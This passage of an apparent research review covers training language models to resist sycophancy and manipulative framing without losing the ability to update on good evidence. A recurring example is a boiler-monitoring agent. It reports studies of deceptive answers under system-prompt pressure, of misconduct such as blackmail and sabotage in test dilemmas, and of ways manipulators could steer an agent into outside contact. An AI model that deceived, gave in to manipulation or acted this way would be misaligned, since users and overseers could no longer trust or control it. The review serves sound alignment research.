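Training against a user's suggestion only partly carried over to five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or examples with wrong labels. RMCT did best, lowering the average rate of following harmful cues from 54.6% to 28.2% on Gemma and from 42.1% to 18.8% on Llama. Some of the improvement on Gemma comes from Gemma's preference for answer D. BCT lowered the average to 42.1% on Gemma and left it unchanged on Llama.

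BCT also made both models more likely to accept an argument for a wrong answer, raising the rate from 73.7% to 82.3% on Gemma and from 50.9% to 74.3% on Llama. When Chua and colleagues introduced BCT, arguments were already among the cues it handled worst.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, offer a possible reason for the weak transfer. They studied models from five families and found, for each kind of cue, a direction in the activations that separates cases where a model gives in from cases where it resists. The directions for different cues often had little in common. For example, a user's suggestion and a planted earlier answer both put an answer in front of the model, but their directions differed and, on Llama, were partly opposed. Training that weakens one direction may therefore leave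 the others unchanged.

### The heads that carry the cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether consistency training removes whatever lets a cue change the answer. They used a small group of attention heads that earlier research had identified. Heads are units that work in parallel within a layer's attention step. Some of these heads draw information from the cued letter when the model is about to answer, and others pass its influence on to the answer.

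The researchers took the questions on which a cue still misled a trained model, replaced the activations of these heads with the values from the plain prompt, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. If training had disabled the heads, this would have corrected few errors. It corrected between 84% and 91% of the errors on Gemma, compared with 82% in the original Gemma, and between 60% and 81% on Llama, compared with 65% in the original Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

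Most of the change seems to happen earlier in the model. The researchers copied a trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks before these heads alone reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrections, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. For BCT on Llama, however, the later layers reproduced a quarter of the corrections. The researchers could not apply the test to RMCT.

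These results suggest why the training isn't selective. The heads carry whichever letter the cue names, so weakening the signal to them reduces the influence of both right and wrong suggestions. The results also suggest that the models keep the mechanism for following cues, which later training might strengthen again. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, harmful-cue following rose from 4.2% to 19.2% in the Llama model trained with RMCT. It also rose in the original Llama, from 55.5% to 69.9%, and after accounting for that general rise, the researchers found no clear relapse.

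### Targets that took the right answer into account

Ordinary BCT sometimes trains a model to reject correct suggestions. The suggested answer was correct on 239 of the training questions. On 144 of those, Gemma's saved answer, which was the training target, was wrong, so Gemma was trained to repeat its mistake. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tried two kinds of target meant to avoid this.

Gold-gated BCT uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer when that is correct and replaces a wrong answer when the cue is right. It drops all other examples.

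Bayes-BCT needs no answer key. It treats the suggestion as evidence from a source that is right with probability r, and draws each target from

P(a) ∝ P₀(a | x) × L(a)

where P₀ is the original model's probability for answer a on the plain prompt. L(a) is r for the suggested option and (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each of the others, with K options in all. Suppose a model gives A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each, and the user suggests B. With r at 0.8, B's share of the targets rises to 84%. A model that was 97% sure of A, with 1% on each of the others, would still have A as its target 87% of the time. This is roughly how a selective model should behave, since it would take advice when it was unsure and resist when it knew better.

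Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT produced a selective model. On Gemma, Bayes-BCT with r at 0.8 lowered harmful-cue following by 19.1 points and helpful-cue following by 27.6. Gold-gated BCT lowered them by 22.9 and 24.3 points. Both preserved more helpful-cue following than ordinary BCT, but mainly because they had less effect overall. On Llama, gold-gated BCT lowered harmful-cue following by only 1.9 points, and Bayes-BCT raised it by 5.2.

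The problem may lie more in the data than in the idea. The prompts gave no sign of which suggestions were good, so a model could fit the gold-gated targets only by already knowing the answer or by learning to defer when it was unsure. Bayes-BCT assumed that suggestions were right 80% of the time, but in the training set they were right only about 20% of the time, so many of its targets taught the model to follow bad advice.

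### What the models could have known about the cues

That 20% also affects what the main result shows about framing. It is about what someone would score by guessing among four or five options, so the suggestions were no help in finding the right answer. They also didn't include who was making them or how that person knew. A model that weighed evidence perfectly would have learned to ignore them, as these models did.

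This is like the earlier boiler example when urgent messages are equally common whether or not the danger is real, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring their tone. The original Gemma also had little judgement to lose. It followed 62% of correct suggestions and 57% of wrong ones on the same questions, so it mostly deferred to whatever the user said.

The experiment therefore shows that consistency training doesn't create discernment, but not whether it destroys discernment that a model already has. Testing that would require cues whose reliability the model can judge, such as the same warning from either the engineer who signs off the boiler or someone who has never seen it. The models were also small and had no chance to reason before answering, though BCT and RMCT were designed for models that do. A larger model might work out which source to believe.

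Still, a model that learns to ignore worthless suggestions may also ignore text that it should read, as larger models have done.

### Larger models that stopped reading their instructions

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, trained two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to stop them from asserting things they would deny when asked neutrally. In most training examples, the system prompt gave the model the goal of agreeing with the user, who then stated a false belief. One of the training methods is equivalent to BCT because its target was the model's own response to the neutral question, including the reasoning.

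The table compares the original models, the models after this BCT-style training, and the models after a modified method called PACT.

| Measure | QwQ: original / BCT-style / PACT | R1: original / BCT-style / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 66.6% / 0.7% / 1.0% | 50.4% / 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Agrees with a user who is right | 91.5% / 76.3% / 77.0% | 88.9% / 50.0% / 52.8% |
| Follows harmless system-prompt rules | 94.2% / 74.8% / 93.6% | 82.4% / 54.8% / 81.4% |
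| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 / 2 / 28 | 28 / 2 / 25 |
| Reasoning mentions the user | 99.8% / 34% / 99.4% | 91.1% / 14% / 97.8% |

The BCT-style training almost eliminated deception, but the models also began to ignore much of the prompt. Before training, QwQ always obeyed an instruction never to use commas. After training, it obeyed 20% of the time. When a system prompt asked the models to help keep a surprise, they often gave it away. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. They think it arose because the training target was written without the system prompt, so the model learned to reason as if the system prompt weren't there. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not fall by more than a point, so a developer relying on them would have missed the problem.

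The same could happen to an agent's standing orders. Suppose a company trains the boiler agent to disregard manipulative text in its system prompt. The agent might also become less likely to follow the rule, in that same prompt, against emailing anyone outside the company.

PACT keeps the same final answers but starts the reasoning with a short note in which the model recognises the pressure and declines to be swayed by it. It also trains the model on ordinary tasks that depend on the system prompt. Together, these changes restored nearly everything in the table except agreement with a user who is right.

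The remaining loss was largest on questions the model couldn't answer without help. On those questions, QwQ agreed with a correct user 82% of the time before PACT and 30% afterwards. Tang and Khanna consider this a reasonable change of policy, because a model with no belief of its own can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one. But before PACT, QwQ agreed with false suggestions on only 58% of these questions, so it may have had some ability to tell which suggestions were right. R1's agreement with a correct user fell from 96% to 77% even on questions it could answer without help, which is harder to defend as caution.

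The training data may explain part of the loss. Every belief that users stated in the sycophancy examples was false, so the models had no examples in which they should have taken the user's belief into account. Chua and colleagues chose their cues at random to avoid teaching models this pattern.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Little would be lost if an agent stopped deferring to mere opinions but still changed its mind when shown evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested these two behaviors separately. After a model had answered a question correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model gave in. After a model had answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer, and they counted how often it corrected itself.

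They then used direct preference optimisation to train four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to keep correct answers under pressure. On the EX-FEVER fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often after training, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often, a loss larger than the gain. When the message framed the same evidence as the user's own view, corrections fell by 48.9 points.

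By contrast, on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same model gave in 41.9 points less often, and its corrections rose by 9.6 points. For three of the four models, training against pressure reduced useful corrections on three of the four datasets, though some of the reductions were only a few points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, gave in more often on every dataset after the training, so its results can't show whether successful training would have reduced its useful corrections.

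Training on both kinds of example at once often helped. On EX-FEVER, it led Llama to give in 26.4 points less often without losing any corrections. But each model had at least one dataset on which the two abilities did not improve together.

The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note it read would have scored perfectly on corrections. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unreliable or false evidence, which an agent will encounter in real use.

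Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to the missing test by stating in the prompt how reliable each source is, for example that it had been right on a certain percentage of earlier questions. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All four followed a source's claim more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher, so these models have some useful sensitivity that consistency training could remove.

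Models that adopted fewer answers from users also tended to adopt fewer from trustworthy sources. Opus 5 adopted a user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the answer came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues then added system prompts that warned the models against deferring to users but didn't mention other sources. The models adopted fewer answers from both users and trustworthy sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87).

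They found the same link inside two smaller open models. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less willing to accept a correction from a reliable source.

Neither of these studies used consistency training. Direct preference optimisation, prompts and deleted weights change a model in different ways, and the link might not be as strong for BCT or RMCT. But both studies suggest that giving in to a user and learning from one rely on much of the same machinery in a model, so any broad attempt to stop a model from giving in will probably put its ability to learn from users at risk.

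### The same problem in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition had found several years earlier that classifiers could become too invariant. They were worried about adversarial examples, which are images with alterations too small for a person to see that still change a classifier's answer. The usual remedy was to train the classifier to give the same label to every image within a certain distance of the original.

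In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the opposite failure, in which a model ignores changes that matter. They changed what an image showed without changing any of a classifier's scores for the 1,000 possible labels. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss, which does not train a network to use every relevant feature once a few of them predict the label well enough.

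A year later, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that training against small alterations could make this failure worse. The paper's simplest example is a classifier that gives every image the same label. No alteration can change its answer, but the classifier is useless, much like an agent that never intervenes.

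Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain how the damage comes about. Let O(x) be the label a person would give to image x, and let

ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change Δ for which O(x + Δ) is a different label

If training requires the same answer for all changes up to size ε, and ε is larger than ε*(x), it requires a wrong answer for at least one image. With a smaller ε, larger changes that don't affect the correct answer can still change the classifier's answer. No single value works, because the number of altered pixels is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a much larger change to the background may leave it a 3.

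The researchers slightly altered images of digits so that people read them as different digits, then tested several classifiers on them. On one set of images, an ordinary classifier gave the new human label 80% of the time, while classifiers trained for robustness gave it between 27% and 58% of the time. One robust classifier had a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. On 50 images altered by hand within that limit, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that such changes never alter the correct label.

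Ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed the problem because the dataset contained no 3 that was only a few pixels away from a 5, so a classifier could do well with crude features. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped somewhat, but the classifiers trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

In consistency training, the pairs of prompts serve the same purpose as ε because they define which differences the model should ignore. Training on a pair in which only one prompt includes "People will die tonight" teaches the boiler agent to ignore a deadline. Developers can check the pairs for added facts, but they can't expect a formula to replace that check. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

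## Can a model learn to weigh framing instead of ignoring it?

A developer can reward a model for making the right decision, even when it differs from the one on the plain prompt, instead of for making the same decision with and without a cue. The model then earns more reward by accepting good warnings and resisting bad ones, which gives it an incentive to tell them apart. Changing the targets is not enough, since the versions of BCT that took into account whether the cue was correct mostly just had a weaker effect. Training that compares or scores a model's responses has done better.

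### Equal amounts of good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions and used the debates as training data:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer. Otherwise the second model tends to copy the first.
2. The models then take turns, up to a total of four. At each turn, a model writes several alternative responses under different instructions. As a persuader it argues from logic, emotion or credibility, and as a listener it is either resistant or accepting. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations.
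3. Each response y gets a score, s(y) = c(y) + Σ s(y′). Here c(y) is 1 if the response gives the correct answer and 0 if not, and the sum covers all the replies y′ that follow from it. A response can therefore score well by leading to correct answers later.
4. When two alternatives give different answers, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response in direct preference optimisation.

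Persuasion-balanced training uses equal numbers of examples where the model should resist persuasion and examples where it should accept it. The researchers also trained models on only one of the two kinds. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Had the right answer, heard a wrong one | Had a wrong answer, heard the right one |
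|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

After training only to resist, the model almost stopped accepting corrections. It did not become better at keeping right answers on this test, and in some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. Two smaller models did learn to resist, but they too became far less willing to accept a correct answer. On a separate test of misinformation, resist-only training did best, so a developer who ran only that test would have chosen the worse model. Resist-only training cut the rate at which the 70B model adopted false claims from 60.8% to 15.1%, compared with 22.7% for balanced training.

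Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what made a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. This is close to what a developer would want from the boiler agent, but it depends on the model having already learned something about the subject. Training may have taught a model something about who scored in the 1966 World Cup final, but not whether an inspector visited a particular boiler in March.

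Training on both kinds of example does not always work either. In Ma and colleagues' joint training, the two abilities did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

### Why a cue that is right half the time earns nothing

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to make a cue useless to the model. They gave Qwen3 models two-option questions with an added claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim favoured the right option in half of the training examples and the wrong one in the other half.

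Suppose a question has two options, the crowd's claim is right half the time, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. A model then earns 0.5 on average whether it always follows the crowd, always opposes it, or guesses without reading the claim. The claim does not change the odds of either option, so the model can earn more only by working out the answer. This would not hold with four options, where following a claim that is right half the time would earn 0.5 on average and guessing would earn only 0.25.

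Wang and colleagues then added terms that make following the crowd less rewarding. When the crowd is wrong, a correct answer earns an extra 0.5 and following the crowd loses 0.5. When the crowd is right, a correct answer earns nothing extra and a wrong one loses 0.3. The average rewards, excluding a small bonus for a readable format, are as follows.

| Strategy | Accuracy reward only | With the added terms |
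|---|---|---|
| Always follow the crowd | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always oppose the crowd | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Guess without reading the claim | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Always answer correctly | 1.00 | 1.25 |

With the added terms, a model that doesn't know the answer earns more by opposing the crowd than by ignoring it. To maximize its expected reward, a model should choose the crowd's option only if it is more than about 61% sure that option is right.

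The trained models did not become contrarian about popular opinion. The next table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept its answer when the researchers added a claim about popular opinion.

| Training examples | Crowd wrong | Crowd right |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.6% | 90.4% |
| Crowd always wrong | 84.2% | 71.2% |
| Crowd right half the time | 80.0% | 89.7% |

The model trained only on misleading crowds (middle row) learned to treat crowds as unreliable, and it often changed its answer when the crowd was right. The model trained on balanced cues resisted wrong crowds nearly as well without this side effect. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% against a wrong crowd and from 83.8% to 91.9% with a right one.

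Supervised training on the same questions sometimes taught a model to say it was judging independently without teaching it to work out the answer. One supervised model was asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors and told that 61 people believed the answer was 900. It wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgement, did no factorisation, and chose 100, although 900 was correct. In a sample of 50 responses per method, the supervised model used such language in 89% and checked its answer by working it out in 12%. The model trained by reinforcement learning used such language in 72% and checked its answer in 91%.

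Still, training on a cue with no predictive value can only teach a model to ignore it. The researchers tested whether their trained model would still accept true endorsements from experts. These endorsements raised its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points for the original model. The researchers took this as a sign that the model checks what experts say. It also shows that the model still used expert opinion, and false endorsements still misled it, lowering its accuracy on the main test to 75.6%, from 84.4% with no cue. To learn which experts to trust, the model would need training examples in which some experts deserve trust and the prompt shows which ones.

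### Telling a reliable source from an unreliable one

Two papers by Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung supply that information. In their artificial task, a model weighs a few clues and picks one of two answers, and then someone disagrees. The prompt states how often that person is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time provides evidence, while someone who is right 50% of the time provides none, so any effect of the second person's disagreement is due to pressure. The disagreement can be worded the same way in both cases.

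In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used supervised training to teach a model to hold firm under pressure. After training, the model resisted pressure in every case, up from 28% before training, but it updated on real evidence in only 1% of cases, down from 88%.

They then achieved 100% on both without changing the model's weights. The model first reads a version of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence kept. Software records the model's activations in a few late layers and copies them into the run on the full prompt. The method also worked on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it stopped three models from ever giving in to insistent pressure and made them accept more corrections. But somebody has to write the version without pressure. That is easy when the pressure is in a separate sentence, but hard when one sentence contains both pressure and evidence,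 such as "As the engineer who signs off this boiler, I cannot in good conscience let it run." Standardised restatement has the same limitation. A variant of the method that needs no second prompt resisted pressure in 73% of cases and updated in 97%.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tried to train a model to weigh framing. They first showed that the usual approach fails because its training labels depend only on whether a message is bare pressure or testimony, which doesn't teach the model to judge how reliable the testimony is. Giving more weight to accepting testimony raised acceptance of reliable sources from 0% to 97%, but rejection of worthless ones fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model accepted 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of worthless ones, so this training destroyed some of the judgement it already had.

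Their remedy is a set of examples with a clear rule for when to change an answer. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability p, and a source that is right with probability r supports the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model's answer is correct become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

These odds are below 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. If the boiler agent is 70% sure that the inspection reports are misfiled and a source that is right 60% of the time says otherwise, the agent should still be 61% sure. If the source is right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should drop to 21%, and it should switch.

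| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 64% |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 72% |
| Supervised training on the correct responses | 50% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 84% |
| IPO, another preference method | 86% |

The supervised model trained on the same correct responses that the preference methods used, yet its decisions showed almost no relation to the source's reliability. This is probably because a response that keeps an answer looks much like one that changes it. Supervised training raises the probability of every word in the correct response, including those a wrong response would share. Preference training shows the model both responses and rewards it for the difference, which lies mostly in the decision. Yang and Yeung's controls fit this explanation but don't test it. They do rule out one alternative, that the model has to see the same question with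 both a reliable and an unreliable source, because it still scored 80% without such matched cases.

Imitation can work when the targets include the working, as they did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's training on when to escalate.

The trained model also deferred less to titles. When "a senior expert" with 50% accuracy disagreed with it, it kept its answer in 85% of cases, up from 44% before training. But it relied on whatever reliability figure came with the testimony. When the source's claimed figure differed from an independent audit's, it followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. Anyone could exploit this by writing "my warnings have been right 95% of the time". The boiler agent would have to take a sender's record from the company's own files and be trained on cases where the sender's claim and the record disagree.

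### When nobody has the right answer

All this training depends on knowing the right decision. Trivia and exam questions have answer keys, and Yang and Yeung's task has a formula. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues list the need for known answers as a limitation of their method. The case of the two missing inspection reports has no answer key, and reasonable people might disagree about whether the agent should write to the safety officer today or wait for the manager's reply.

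The developer does not need to know how the case turned out, though. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of mind by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to the wrong answer and an unsupported claim can be true by luck. By that standard, a panel could decide what a careful person would do with this folder without learning whether the inspector came. The panel's judgement would then be the answer key, although it would take longer to produce and be more open to dispute than a list of trivia answers.

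In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) partly removed the need for an answer key. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite positions and recorded the model's answer to each without pressure. They then added a user who claimed authority and argued for one of the positions. The reward favoured answers close to the pressure-free answer for the same evidence, so the model had to resist the user and still follow the evidence. On opinion questions, this training made Mistral-7B's answers vary less with the strength of the pressure and differ more between the two passages.

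For the boiler agent, the two passages could be a folder with the inspector's admission and a folder with a log showing that the boiler was cold. The pressure-free answer is only a reference point, so a bad decision on a calm message would again become the target. The method also treats all evidence in the prompt as sound, even a forged log. One term in the reward penalises agreeing with the position the user pushes even when the evidence supports it, so the training may push the model slightly toward contradicting users.

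### Separate rules for checking and for outside contact

A developer may not need one answer to the question of how much framing should count. It could count for some of the boiler agent's actions and not for others:

- Framing may change how quickly the agent checks the facts and whom it asks inside the company.
- Only facts that the agent has verified may change whether it contacts anyone outside.

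If an email says "any ethical being would report this", the agent can open the fuel log now instead of this evening and write to the safety officer as well as the manager, but it sends nothing to the regulator. It treats these actions differently because an unnecessary look at the fuel log wastes a few minutes, while nobody can fully take back an accusation sent to a regulator. In the earlier calculation, the chance of danger was still 10% even where fake urgency had made tone worthless as evidence, and that is enough to justify a quick look.

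A fact counts as verified only if it comes from a source the sender could not have written. A second email repeating the claim doesn't qualify, nor does an attachment from the same person. The agent should also use the company's directory to choose whom to ask, because a manipulator could suggest an accomplice. Slavkovik and colleagues' escalation ladder lets an agent skip a step when a matter is urgent. Under this rule, the urgency would have to be a verified fact, such as a restart time in the plant's schedule.

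With v for the facts the agent has verified and n for the framing, the restriction on outside contact is

P(outside contact | v, n) = P(outside contact | v)

This differs from ordinary invariance because framing can change what the agent finds. Suppose the inspector's admission is in an archive that the agent rarely opens. The agent finds the admission in 40 of 100 runs with a calm message and in 90 of 100 with an alarmed one. It writes to the regulator in half of the runs where it finds the admission, which is 20 calm runs and 45 alarmed ones. RMCT would count the difference of 25 percentage points as a failure and train the agent to look less hard or report less often. Yet the agent has followed the rule, because it reports equally often under both framings once it has the same evidence.

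A developer can avoid this by starting each training run after the checks are complete, with the findings already in the prompt, and applying RMCT only to what the agent does next. The company can also enforce the restriction in software by holding every email to an outside address until a person has seen the evidence for it. Nobody appears to have tested this division of actions. The closest support comes from *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which found that giving in to pressure and correcting a mistake behave like a single tendency when a model cannot finish its reasoning, but like two separate tendencies when it has room to reason. That finding concerns only time to think, and the boiler agent would also need time to look things up.

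A manipulator could still waste the agent's time by sending fifty alarmed messages a day, which could keep it searching archives and delay its response to a real warning. The company would have to limit how much checking one sender can trigger.

### When checking takes too long

A real emergency is the hardest case for this rule. Suppose an operator writes at 9:50 that the pressure is climbing and the relief valve is stuck. The manager doesn't answer, and checking the valve would take an hour. An agent that waits for proof before contacting anyone outside could let people die.

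Much of the useful help in those ten minutes is inside the company. The agent can alert the control room, the safety officer and everyone on shift at once, and they can shut the boiler down or leave the building. A regulator who reads an email the next morning is too late to help. The operator can also phone the fire brigade before the agent could establish what is happening. Some checks take only seconds, and if the agent can read the boiler's pressure sensor, it can verify whether the pressure is above the limit.

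This doesn't cover cases where the sensor is broken, the control room is empty and the operator can't call. For such cases, a company could approve one exception in advance, allowing the agent to call emergency services when a message describes an immediate threat to life and nobody inside responds within a few minutes. Emergency services can quickly find out whether a call is genuine, and the agent doesn't need to accuse anyone. The exception would not cover contacting regulators or journalists.

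The drawback of the exception is that manipulators would learn which words trigger it, which would lead to some false calls. Without the exception, the company accepts that the agent will occasionally fail to call for help when no one else could. Letting the agent act on any sufficiently frightening message would be worse than either option, because anyone who can write such a message would control the agent's outside contacts.

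### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Training cases can't cover every emergency, so the agent has to apply the rule to situations its developer didn't anticipate. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on correct behaviour with training that also gives the reasons for it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or get a person blamed for a crime.

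The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the test and in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to such cases using extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions included telling the AI to object openly to an unjust rule while leaving the final decision to people. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

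Training on cases quite unlike the test was even more efficient. In these cases, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the AI only had to explain what the user should consider. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the explanations was crucial. Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%.

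A developer could build similar data for the boiler agent. A worker might ask the model whether to report two missing inspections, and the response would explain why to look for the reports first, who could be hurt by waiting, and who by a false accusation. It could also explain why a frightened message deserves a quick check.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about framing, because the researchers did not vary a scenario's tone while keeping its facts fixed. They did change one morally irrelevant detail, and found that giving the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude made misconduct more common. They suspect that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in fiction would. If so, dramatic wording could have a similar effect, and training on reasons might reduce it. That training could also backfire, since a model that has learned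 to take ethical arguments seriously may be more easily swayed by a stranger who writes about what any ethical being would do. Testing a model on the four boiler messages before and after this training would show which effect is larger.
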